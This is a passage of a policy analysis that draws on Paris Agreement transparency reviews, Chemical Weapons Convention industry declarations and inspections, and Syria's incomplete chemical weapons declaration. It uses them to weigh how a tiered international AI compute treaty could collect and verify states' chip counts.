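A technical expert review checks whether a report follows the rules and considers the state's progress towards its target. Reviewers normally visit the country for its first report, though a developing country can opt for a centralised review instead. At the end of the review week, the team gives the state a draft list of improvements, called "recommendations" where the rule is mandatory and "encouragements" where it isn't. The state then comments on the draft, and the team should finish the review within 12 months of starting it.

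The team is not allowed to assess whether the state's target is ambitious enough, whether its policies are adequate, or whether a donor has given enough. Unlike Kyoto's reviewers, it also cannot replace a reported figure.

This deference extends to conditional targets. Many developing countries promise a deeper cut if they receive money or technology. In May 2026 the experts who lead the review teams agreed that the state, not the review team, should assess whether those conditions were met (UNFCCC, *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2026). If the state reports that they were only partly met, the team does not measure it against the deeper target unless the state asks. The state therefore decides which of its own targets reviewers use, an arrangement that would not work for a tier line.

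After the review, other governments can question the state in writing and at a public session. Only 49 parties had been through this by July 2026.

### When a report is missing

If a state's report is more than 12 months late, the UNFCCC's staff arrange for the state to attend one of those public sessions without a report. Every party has to attend a session anyway, so this is hardly a penalty.

The case also goes to the committee set up under Article 15 of the Agreement. In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases over missing targets and reports, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). It writes to the state, sends reminders and offers a consultation. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 13 overdue mandatory reports arrived. The letters may have helped, but nine reports also came in from least developed countries and small island states, which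 had no duty to file, so some of the 13 would probably have arrived without the letters.

Twelve states had not answered any of the committee's letters by July 2026. The committee's members disagreed about whether to name the states publicly and postponed the decision until September.

The committee can do even less when a state files a report that breaks the rules. It may take up "significant and persistent" inconsistencies, but only with the state's consent, and in July it was still working out what those words mean. C2ES contrasts the committee with Kyoto's, which could impose penalties. The Paris committee's most formal step is a finding of fact, for instance that a state has not filed. Such a finding would not change the state's obligations, including its target, or its access to flexibility.

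Eighteen months after the Paris Agreement's reporting deadline, 14 of the 119 states with a clear duty to report had not fully met it, when an unflattering figure would have caused them little beyond embarrassment. Their record therefore can't show how states would behave if the figures they reported moved them between tiers under an AI treaty.

### Staff, consultants and missing data

In its June 2026 synthesis of what developing countries wrote about preparing their reports, the UNFCCC uses "many" to mean more than 20 parties. Many relied on a handful of trained people in one climate office, so they lost the knowledge of how to compile the report when someone resigned. Many also depended heavily on international consultants for the technical work, including the inventory. Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended Greece for a similar fault.

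Much of the underlying data did not exist, so better staff would not have solved everything. Many countries reported significant gaps in their data on energy, waste, farming and forests. Some had weak laws, or none, requiring other ministries and agencies to supply figures regularly. Companies were hard to involve when their emissions data were commercially sensitive. Reviewers can recommend improvements, but Transparency Partnership's *Technical Expert Review* (2026) notes that countries cannot resolve some recommendations because they lack data or resources.

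These accounts come from governments that want more funding and so have a reason to stress their difficulties. On the other hand, most of the evidence comes from the 91 countries that managed to file, and it largely leaves out those that didn't, which are probably worse off.

The Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency pays for training, data systems and staff through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international environmental fund. According to C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), the initiative secured funding for the first and second reports of all developing countries. Yet 47 of the 75 poorest and island states had filed nothing by July 2026. Some may have used their discretion not to report, but the complaints in the synthesis suggest other reasons. Many countries found the GEF's procedures long and complicated, with significant delays between submitting a proposal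 and receiving the money. They also said that support was tied to single projects. A country that hires a team for one report and loses it before the next will have to pay to train new people.

Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) put even expedited approval of funding at three to four months. The UNFCCC's advisory group on reporting could not afford its regular regional training workshops in 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts*.

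### Too few reviews

Reviewers carried out no inventory reviews in 2024. The UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories and other information* (2024) explains that the parties had moved that year's deadline for industrial countries' inventories from April to 31 December, to match the first transparency reports, so there was almost nothing to review. In 2023 the UNFCCC received 42 inventories and organised individual reviews of nine, according to its *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories and other information* (2023), which gives no reason for the low number.

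The new system provides better evidence of a shortage. In October 2025 the UNFCCC reported that a growing number of experts from developed countries were turning down invitations because of limited funding and other work. The shortage was of money and experts' time, not of trained people. Global Issues reported 1,700 certified reviewers by June 2025, while the 44 teams formed by that September had needed 335 places. The lead reviewers noted in May 2026 that plans for the rest of that year and for 2027 depended on extra funds.

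As a result, many reports are waiting for review. By 10 July 2026 teams had carried out 84 reviews, against at least 133 first reports filed. They had done 44 of those reviews since the end of September. At that pace they would finish the remaining 50 or so around May 2027, some five months after the second reports fall due. Countries that have never had a review may wait longest. In *Transparency Outlook*, a March 2026 presentation, the UNFCCC official Icmeli counted ten reports from English-speaking Africa, of which reviewers had examined two. A group review of several least developed countries, held in Kigali in May 2026, was meant to speed up the process.

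Reviewers under a compute treaty would have fewer long reports to review, since most states would have little to declare. But they would need working knowledge of data centres, and the companies they would be checking pay well for that knowledge. Unpaid leave from a ministry, or a travel grant, is unlikely to attract enough qualified reviewers.

### Where the chips are

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, maps where the big cloud companies rent out AI chips. It separates countries whose clouds offer chips suited to training from those that mostly have chips for running finished models. It calls everywhere else "Compute Desert", with no such chips for rent. The Oxford group later counted 32 countries with AI data centres, in figures the *New York Times* published in June 2025. American and Chinese companies ran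 more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since worked with the same researchers on a standard way to measure the public cloud compute available inside each country, using what cloud companies disclose about their services. This method is good for showing which countries have any public cloud compute. It can't determine a country's tier, because the companies list which types of chip they offer in a place but not how many, and their lists leave out the chips that firms and governments keep for their own use.

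If the Oxford count is roughly right, some 160 states have no large AI site and would have almost nothing to declare, so it would hardly matter if their offices were weak. Suppose a country's universities and banks own 200 H100-equivalents and its ministry finds only half of them. The declaration is wrong by 50 percent, but the country is still far below a tier line at 10,000.

A very low reporting threshold would create a lot of work for a poor state, for a figure that affects nobody else. Under the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, an official would have to ask every university, bank and phone company before declaring that the country had nothing to report. A treaty could reasonably excuse states with no large site from the detailed register and require them only to confirm each year that nothing has changed.

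### One foreign-owned site

Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre in the same country, with 40,000 H100-equivalents installed in four stages of 10,000. The first stage alone takes the country over the threshold. When the site is complete, the company holds 99.5 percent of the national stock, so the national total depends almost entirely on a figure that the company supplies, and the ministry's survey of universities barely affects it.

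A poorer country may not be ready to ask a company for its chip numbers. If help with reporting took three to four months to approve, as expedited climate funding does, the first 90-day update under Scher and colleagues' draft would be due before the ministry could hire anyone. The country might also lack a law that compels the company to answer, and the company might call the numbers a trade secret, as firms do with emissions data. And a government that has spent years trying to attract an investor will be slow to accuse it of filing a false report.

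In other respects, reporting on a single data centre is easier than compiling a climate inventory. The building has one operator, a set of invoices and a power contract, whereas nobody can count every cow or rubbish dump in a country. A site of that size needs about 40 megawatts, so it must have permits and a grid connection well before the first chip arrives. The government has the most leverage at that point and could make quarterly chip counts a condition of the permit. The company's home state could file the same count separately, giving the treaty body two figures to compare, though both would still be based on the company's records.

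There is therefore more reason to worry about poorer states than their share of the world's chips suggests, but only about a few of them at a time. The climate treaties have to support reporting in well over a hundred developing countries. A compute treaty could concentrate its money and experts on the few where a large computing site is under construction, and send them before the site opens.

An AI treaty should not copy the Paris rule that a state judges its own capacity and no one may question its judgment. A state hosting a site with 40,000 chips could claim for years, perhaps truthfully, that it lacked the staff to report, while the site ran undeclared. Basing lighter reporting on the size of a state's largest site, rather than on national income or membership of a list, would prevent this and would also bring Singapore back under full reporting.

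The treaty would also need a rule for states that file nothing. If they were placed in the lowest tier by default, a host country could stay there by never setting up a reporting office. Placing them all in the top tier would punish dozens of countries that have no chips. The ozone treaty's staff used their own information to classify four countries that had not reported, and a similar approach could work here, since a site with 10,000 chips or more is usually visible from outside. The treaty body could use permits, power connections and satellite images to assign a provisional tier, which would apply until the state produced its own count.

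## Chemical industry declarations

Under the ozone and climate treaties, states report national totals. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, also requires them to list individual factories, and international inspectors visit a sample. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make inks, pesticides or plastics, so the treaty's 193 parties have to monitor an industry they want to keep. Like an AI data centre, a chemical plant is legal and usually private, its owner has commercial secrets to protect, and somebody could misuse it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the system, and its permanent staff, the Secretariat, carries out the inspections.

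### Tiers for factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, whose criteria appear in the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 covers weapons agents with little or no peaceful purpose, such as VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that can go into weapons and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals and might be able to make weapons materials.

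All declared Schedule 1 facilities are open to inspection. For other facilities, the treaty sets two yearly quantities. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* gives the quantities for Schedule 2 chemicals, the treaty text kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives those for Schedule 3, and guidance from India's national authority (NACWC) gives those for unlisted chemicals.

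| Chemical | State must declare the site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

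A plant's treatment depends on its declared tonnage, measured against two thresholds. A site below the first is not listed, a site between the two must file paperwork, and a site above the second must also admit inspectors. This is a working tier system that reclassifies sites automatically, without a vote. However, the tiers apply to sites rather than states, so a state with 500 large plants has the same treaty obligations as a state with five.

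The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds makes small lies less useful. A company that makes 12 tonnes of a part B chemical could avoid inspection by declaring 9, but the site would remain on the register with an output suspiciously close to the inspection threshold. To stay off the register, the company would have to hide more than 11 tonnes. Under a compute treaty with a single threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site that declared 9,900 would drop off the register, but a second threshold at 1,000 would keep it on.

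Under Schedule 2, a site can be inspected if it exceeded the limit in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next one. If a site makes 12 tonnes in 2025 and 8 tonnes a year afterwards, inspectors can keep coming until the end of 2028. The ozone treaty had no such rule. A compute treaty should have one, because it would stop a state from changing tiers by moving chips abroad shortly before the reporting date. Counting expected holdings would be just as useful, since a data centre's owner knows years ahead roughly how many chips the building will hold.

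The schedules are harder to copy for an AI treaty. They let the treaty require declarations for 1 kg of BZ but not for 199 tonnes of an ordinary solvent, because a chemical's identity is a good guide to its danger. The type of chip doesn't show how it is used, since the same H100 can train a model or serve customers. The closest parallel to a data centre is the fourth class, which covers plants that are a concern because of what they could make. That class is also the largest, with 4,617 of the 5,502 declared sites at the end of 2024.

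### From the company to The Hague

Suppose a British company made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025. Ink makers use this chemical, but it can also be used to make mustard gas, and it is listed in part B of Schedule 2. The company files an electronic form with the UK's national authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero that can legally require it. The form gives the site's address and owner, the plant's capacity, the quantities produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and what the chemical was for.

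The national authority sends the site's declaration to the OPCW with those of other companies. It also adds up the country's production and trade in each listed chemical and files the totals, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. Under an Indian bill published by Indian Kanoon, the country's own authority would check companies' declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness before sending them abroad.

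Governments must declare past activity within 90 days of the end of the year, so the figures for 2025 were due on 31 March 2026. Plans for 2026 were due on 1 November 2025, 60 days before the year began. If a company later decides on extra production, its government must declare it at least five days before it starts. Plans for Schedule 1 facilities are due 90 days before the year begins.

A compute treaty could adopt the national authority model almost unchanged. It could also require declarations of both plans and results, which give the Secretariat two figures to compare for the same site and year. For example, a chemical company that planned to make 4 tonnes and made 12 would need to explain the difference.

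### Who files, and when

72 states had filed declarations for 2025 by the March 2026 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2024, 76 states filed on time and another 25 filed over the next 12 months, so about a quarter of the filers were late.

Some states were much later than others. Belgium, which has a large chemical industry, missed the 2025 deadline by one day, though it also missed both deadlines for its 2026 plans. Indonesia was four months late. Kuwait's figures for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, one day before its 2025 figures were due. Three states, including two rich ones, Ireland and Singapore, warned the Secretariat before the latest deadline that they would have difficulties. Poverty and weak administration therefore explain less of the lateness in chemical declarations than of the lateness under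 the Paris Agreement.

The other 92 parties filed nothing for 2024. Most of them probably have no relevant plants, but a missing declaration doesn't prove it. Eleven states removed this doubt by filing a "nil declaration", which takes an official very little work.

### The American delay

Founding members of the Chemical Weapons Convention owed their first industry declarations within 30 days of its entry into force, by the end of May 1997. The United States, a founding member, had no industry figures to send because no law required its companies to report. Congress passed that law in October 1998. In mid-1999 the Commerce Department was still only proposing the detailed rules, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, and took comments until 20 August. The United States submitted its industry declarations in 2000, about three years late. Until then,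 inspectors could visit declared plants in other countries but had no list of American plants to choose from.

The government had accepted the duty to declare chemical plants but lacked the legal means to do so, and nothing in this history suggests that it wanted to hide them. A government can declare its own weapons without a new law because it owns them, but it can't report what a private company makes unless it can compel the company to answer. Still, a legislature is part of the state, and delaying a bill for years is a choice, so the lack of a law can also reflect some lack of will.

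A treaty body can tell fairly well whether a state is unable to report or is refusing to by checking what the state has in place. If the state has no reporting law, it needs a bill and a deadline for passing it. If it has a law but only one official, it needs staff or money. If it has both the law and the resources but still doesn't report the figure, it is more likely to be refusing. Gaps in the law remain common. In 2022, only 108 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, or 56 percent, had full legislation on inspectors' access to facilities, and 109 had it for Schedule 2 reporting (OPCW, 2022).

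The United States would face the same problem under a compute treaty. Since January 2025 it has had no federal rule requiring companies to report their large clusters. Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days to file a register of chips, but Congress took about 18 months just to pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would be safer to require each state to have its reporting law in force before it joins.

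### What inspectors find

The OPCW (2025) gives the figures for 2024 in its annual report.

| Class | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of those open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

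At this pace, inspectors will visit the average plant in the last class once every 32 years. The Secretariat carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 and has not fully recovered. The whole programme used 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, equivalent to about ten people working full-time, not counting preparation and office work.

The Secretariat picks Schedule 2 sites by risk, considering how toxic the chemical is and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. Companies must not be able to predict when they will be inspected. A computer draws Schedule 3 sites and other facilities at random. According to the OPCW (2011), the draw for other facilities weights each site by what the Secretariat knows about it and by a formula that spreads inspections fairly among regions. A compute treaty should keep the random draw but drop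 the regional formula. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few countries, and spreading visits evenly among regions would send inspectors away from those countries.

Inspectors often found declarations incomplete, and in 108 of the 200 inspections they recommended that the state provide more information. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Three of the 137 other facilities turned out not to qualify for inspection because of mistakes in their declarations. If those 137 were typical, about 100 of the 4,441 sites on the list shouldn't be there.

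All three of those mistakes put a site on the list that didn't belong there. Routine inspections can't find a plant that a government wrongly left out, because inspectors choose from the declared sites. They test whether a declaration is correct but provide little evidence about whether it is complete. This gap mattered far more when Syria submitted a false declaration of its weapons.

The chemical inspection procedure would suit chips better than training runs. Inspectors of a Schedule 2 site give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours and come at most twice a year. A company could hardly remove 10,000 H100s, some 1,250 servers, within two days without anyone noticing, but it could stop a training run and delete the logs in minutes. Chemical inspectors can also take samples to look for undeclared substances, as they did on six visits in 2024, whereas a finished computation leaves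 no residue to sample. Checking training runs would need devices that record activity all year.

### When exporter and importer disagree

Trade declarations provide the best direct measure of accuracy because two governments report the same shipments. Each state declares its yearly imports and exports of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical by partner country, and the Secretariat compares the two countries' figures.

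The declarations for 2023 included 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and the two governments' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 percent. Small rounding errors can't explain this, because OPCW guidance (2022) counts a difference as a discrepancy only when it exceeds the chemical's yearly declaration threshold. The rate was similar in 2019, at 581 out of 817 transfers, or 71 percent, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*.

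The share of wrong declarations is lower than 70 percent, because one error is enough to cause a mismatch. If the two sides err independently and equally often, and never make the same error, each is wrong about 45 percent of the time. This estimate is crude, but it shows how poor the data are even where lying would bring little benefit. Some mismatches may arise because a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two sides declare it in different years. One customs office might also count a weak mixture that another ignores. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines on what counts as an import or an export. A WTO guide presents them as a way to reduce the discrepancies, but the mismatch rate was still 71 percent for 2019.

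Declarations are much more consistent for Schedule 1 chemicals. For 2023, states declared 29 transfers, and both the sending and receiving states had notified and declared 28 of them. It probably helps that such shipments are few and well guarded, but states also give notice of each transfer instead of relying only on a yearly total.

A compute treaty should use the Chemical Weapons Convention's method for Schedule 1 chemicals. The exporting and importing states could each report every large shipment of chips, with serial numbers. If 5,000 chips left one country and 3,000 arrived in the other, the treaty body would know which two governments to ask. Factory totals alone can't show which governments were involved. If the treaty relied on yearly totals instead, its staff might face hundreds of accidental mismatches and have little chance of spotting a deliberate one. Smugglers would file no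 notices, so matching would catch careless governments more often than those determined to cheat.

### Keeping company figures secret

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies partly by limiting what other governments can see. On request, the Secretariat gives any party a list of declared Schedule 2 sites with their addresses, owners, main activities and chemicals, so a party can notice if a plant it knows about is missing. The Secretariat does not share the plants' capacity, the tonnages or the purposes for which companies used the chemicals.

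For Schedule 3 chemicals, even the Secretariat receives a site's output only as a range. The ranges in *Codes for Schedule 3 Chemical Production Ranges*, from India's Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals, start with 30 to 200 tonnes and 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and end with everything above 100,000 tonnes. The inspection threshold is also 200 tonnes, so the range shows whether a plant is above it.

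Both devices would work for data centres, and companies would probably welcome them. They would work less well for sorting states into tiers. Ten sites that each report between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents could together hold anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000. The chemical treaty avoids this problem by collecting national totals separately, and a compute treaty could do the same. But where one company owns nearly all of a country's chips, the national total would reveal roughly how many that company has.

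One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, and the OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its annual report. A compute treaty with tiered obligations could not allow that much secrecy. It could keep a state's exact chip count confidential, but it would have to publish the state's tier so that other governments know which obligations apply.

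### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections when routine visits can't settle a suspicion. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection in any other party, which has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members). No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years.

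Recent events make it hard to believe that the threat of a challenge inspection has been enough to deter cheating. Allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war reached the OPCW, and the states involved chose to talk under the Council's supervision. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) described the allegations as a serious concern, but said that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". States have good reasons to hold back, since an accuser may have to reveal intelligence, looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and invites a challenge in return.

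The voting rule is still worth copying to replace the American and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft. Both countries have accepted the rule for chemical plants, including military ones, though they might resist it for data centres that hold secret models.

The weakness of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention is that only governments can request them. A compute treaty could let its own staff demand an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. They could do so when shipment records exceed a state's declared stock by a set amount, say 5,000 H100-equivalents, and the state hasn't explained the difference within 30 days. The margin would need to be generous, because the chemical trade figures suggest that many of the first discrepancies would be clerical errors.

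## Syria's false chemical weapons declaration

No state requested a challenge inspection in Syria, but the OPCW's staff spent more than ten years warning members that the country's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Inspectors confirmed this in May 2026, about 17 months after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell, when they found dozens of bombs and rockets that the government had never declared.

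Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under Western pressure, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. It shipped its declared chemicals abroad in 2014, and the receiving countries destroyed them all. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Anyone who checked these results only against the declaration would have concluded that Syria had disarmed.

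### Questions and amendments

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team interviewed people who had worked in the weapons programme, took samples at sites and studied the documents it could get. When this evidence did not match the declaration, the team asked the government to explain, and it asked further questions if the answer was poor.

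Assad's government eventually acknowledged that its first declaration was incomplete. It amended the document many times in response to what inspectors found, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The amendments alone could not show that Syria was lying, because honest officials with poor records might have made them too, as would a government that admitted only what inspectors could already prove.

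The team sorted its doubts into 26 "outstanding issues" and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syria may never have declared some of these, and it declared others without giving inspectors a way to verify what had happened to them (OPCW, 2024). If a state says it used up or destroyed a batch before inspectors arrived, they have nothing left to measure. Scher and colleagues' rule that broken chips still count would avoid this problem in an AI treaty.

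Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only the state can declare its weapons, so the OPCW could not correct Syria's declaration the way Kyoto's review teams could correct emissions reports. The declaration remained in force while the list of objections to it grew.

### After the government fell

The new Syrian authorities let inspectors in from March 2025, after what the Executive Council called "more than 11 years of obstruction" in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). In June 2025 a new Office of Special Missions took over the assessment team's work. Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved.

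Even with the government's help, checking them is slow. Inspectors visited four declared and 15 suspected locations between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the OPCW's January report. At that pace, the remaining 85 or more suspected locations would take nearly five years. Inspectors also left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, and did not resume field visits until around the beginning of May.

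Inspectors can take months to resolve a single question. They sampled a set of buried barrels in August 2025 and in January gave Syria the laboratory results, which showed a chemical warfare agent. They took four more samples that month and found a second agent, but did not share those results until May. Interviews were also hard to arrange. The OPCW asked to speak to 23 people, and the authorities said 11 were available. Documents have been easier to obtain. Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages by June 2026, according to a briefing by its UN ambassador reported in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

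A government that wants to make a full declaration can still lose track of what it inherited. In Syria, some evidence is permanently lost. Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep them from radicals. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW, prompting the Syrian army to investigate.

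The main discovery came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites in the coastal and central regions. A Syrian official told Reuters, in a report quoted by Al-Bab (2026), that the teams had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons. Some of the bombs matched those used in attacks in 2017, and the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

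On 15 June Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions and two storage sites to its declaration, as the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in September (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). In August inspectors confirmed that the inventories matched the amended declaration and watched the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first Syrian munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

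The amended declaration is probably still incomplete. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that they believe was used to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to a Syrian state news agency report, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). There were 19 unresolved issues when Assad fell and still 19 in September 2026. That count is a poor measure of progress, because inspectors can find a bomb store without resolving the issue that led them to it.

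At the September meeting, Russia's representative accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process for more than ten years to put pressure on Syria. He also doubted that all the finds belonged to Assad's forces, since armed groups had controlled much of the country and Islamic State had used chemical weapons too. Islamic State did use them, and some of the smaller finds may have a complicated history. But that does not explain the aerial bombs, because the armed groups had no air force to drop them. The discoveries also make it hard to argue that the OPCW had kept the case open for no good reason.

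### Concealment or poor records

Finding an undeclared stock does not prove that a government lied. Albania had already joined the convention when officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in bunkers near Tirana in 2002. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s, and later governments seem not to have known about it. Albania declared the stock in 2003 and had destroyed it by 2007.

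Libya's case is closer to Syria's. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent. After it fell in 2011, the new authorities declared several hundred mustard-filled munitions that it had left out. Gaddafi's government had both owned the undeclared munitions and written the declaration, so it is much less likely than in Albania's case that they were simply forgotten.

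Syria's armed forces kept using chemical weapons that the government said it no longer had. Somebody in the chain of command knew where the sarin was, so poor records can't be the main explanation for the false declaration. To judge whether a country had deliberately left chips out of its declaration, a treaty body could ask who held the purchase records and whether the hardware was running. A university might forget a rack of old processors in a basement, but a ministry can't plausibly forget 10,000 H100s while paying for their electricity.

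### Seven years to a sanction

The assessment team's doubts had no effect on Syria's status for six years. Evidence that Syria had used the weapons changed that. In April 2020, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. If Syria still had sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all of it.

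On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had;
- resolve every outstanding issue with its first declaration.

Syria had done none of them when the deadline passed in October. No penalty followed automatically, and the next step needed a vote of the full membership. That vote took place in April 2021, more than six months after the deadline and about seven years after the team began its work.

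Members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to the London-based newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The convention requires two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so the motion passed with 85 percent. It would have failed with 64 percent if abstentions had counted as votes against. Russia, China and Iran voted against it. Under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, China's vote alone would have blocked the suspension.

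The penalty was light. Syria lost its votes in the OPCW's two governing bodies, the right to stand for election to the Council and the right to hold office. It stayed a member, could still attend meetings and submit papers, and was still bound by all its obligations. Newsday reported that the OPCW had never imposed such a sanction on a member before, but Reuters called it "largely symbolic". The sanction did not lead Syria to declare the missing weapons, and nothing suggests that Assad's government changed course because of it.

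Abdulghany argues in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an opinion piece on a Syrian human rights group's website, that the suspension rested on the finding that Syria had used the weapons, not on its incomplete documents. The OPCW has cited both reasons. But the gaps in the documents had been on record since 2014, and states acted only after investigators attributed specific attacks to the Syrian air force. That is a bad sign for a compute treaty, because underreporting compute would rarely cause anything as visible as a gas attack. The nearest equivalent might be a state releasing a model that seems too capable to have been trained on its declared chips. Even that would be weak evidence, because algorithms improve so fast.

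### Rights restored with the file still open

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights once it had completed all three measures. In November 2025, members let the Executive Council restore the rights before Syria had completed the measures, "taking into account any progress made", and said that this set no precedent. By May 2026 Syria had completed none of the measures, although the new government was cooperating.

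The Council did so on 9 July 2026, exactly six years after the 90-day demand. Qatar proposed the decision, 66 other states co-sponsored it, and the Council adopted it by consensus. According to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026), the Council cited the amended declaration and the first steps towards destroying what inspectors had found.

This decision was reasonable because the officials who had lied were out of power, and punishing their successors for cooperating too slowly would have given them less reason to cooperate. But it shows that the original condition was badly designed. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would ever be possible. If even a willing government can't meet a condition, other states will either keep the penalty forever or drop the condition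 when it becomes inconvenient. An AI treaty would do better to set a test that a cooperative state can pass, such as opening every suspected site, handing over all purchase records and explaining each discrepancy with documents.

### Proving that nothing else exists

Inspectors could verify Syria's declared weapons almost perfectly because they had a list of what to count and could tell when they had finished. They have no such list for undeclared weapons. The 100 or so suspected locations come from information that the OPCW happens to have, so any site that nobody has mentioned is missing. Inspectors could visit every suspected location and still not know whether Syria had declared everything. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with North Korea's first declaration in 1992.

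The search is also expensive. By May 2026 states had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's fund for its Syria missions, on top of more than €48 million received for destroying the declared stock in 2013 and 2014.

A treaty with compute tiers would be easier to verify in one respect. A handful of hidden chemical bombs can kill hundreds of people, so the OPCW has to look for every one. A state's compute tier depends only on whether its total is above or below a threshold. If a state declares 6,000 H100-equivalents and the next tier starts at 10,000, inspectors need to rule out a hidden stock of 4,000, and missing a few hundred wouldn't matter. If the state declares 9,500, they have to rule out 500, which would be far below what satellites can reliably detect. The treaty body could therefore spend most of its effort on states that declare figures just under a threshold.

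### Failure or success

The review of Syria's declaration could reasonably be called a failure. Assad's government kept sarin, and its forces used it in 2017 while the assessment team was still asking questions. The team could not search the country freely or quickly penalise evasive answers. The truth came out only because rebels overthrew the government, which no treaty can plan for.

There is also a good case that the OPCW's persistence was useful. Its staff refused to call Syria's declaration complete, and kept refusing for 12 years, even though accepting it would have been convenient for everyone once the declared chemicals were gone in 2014. As a result, the new government inherited specific questions and a legal duty to answer them, and inspectors knew which sites to visit first. If the OPCW had closed the case, looters or armed groups might have reached the bombs before inspectors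 did.

Both accounts are fair, but the failure matters more for an AI treaty. The OPCW's persistence was useful in 2026 because old bombs are still dangerous. Learning in 2038 that a state had been in the wrong tier since 2026 would be of little use, because by then the hidden chips would be scrap and the models trained on them would have been finished years earlier.

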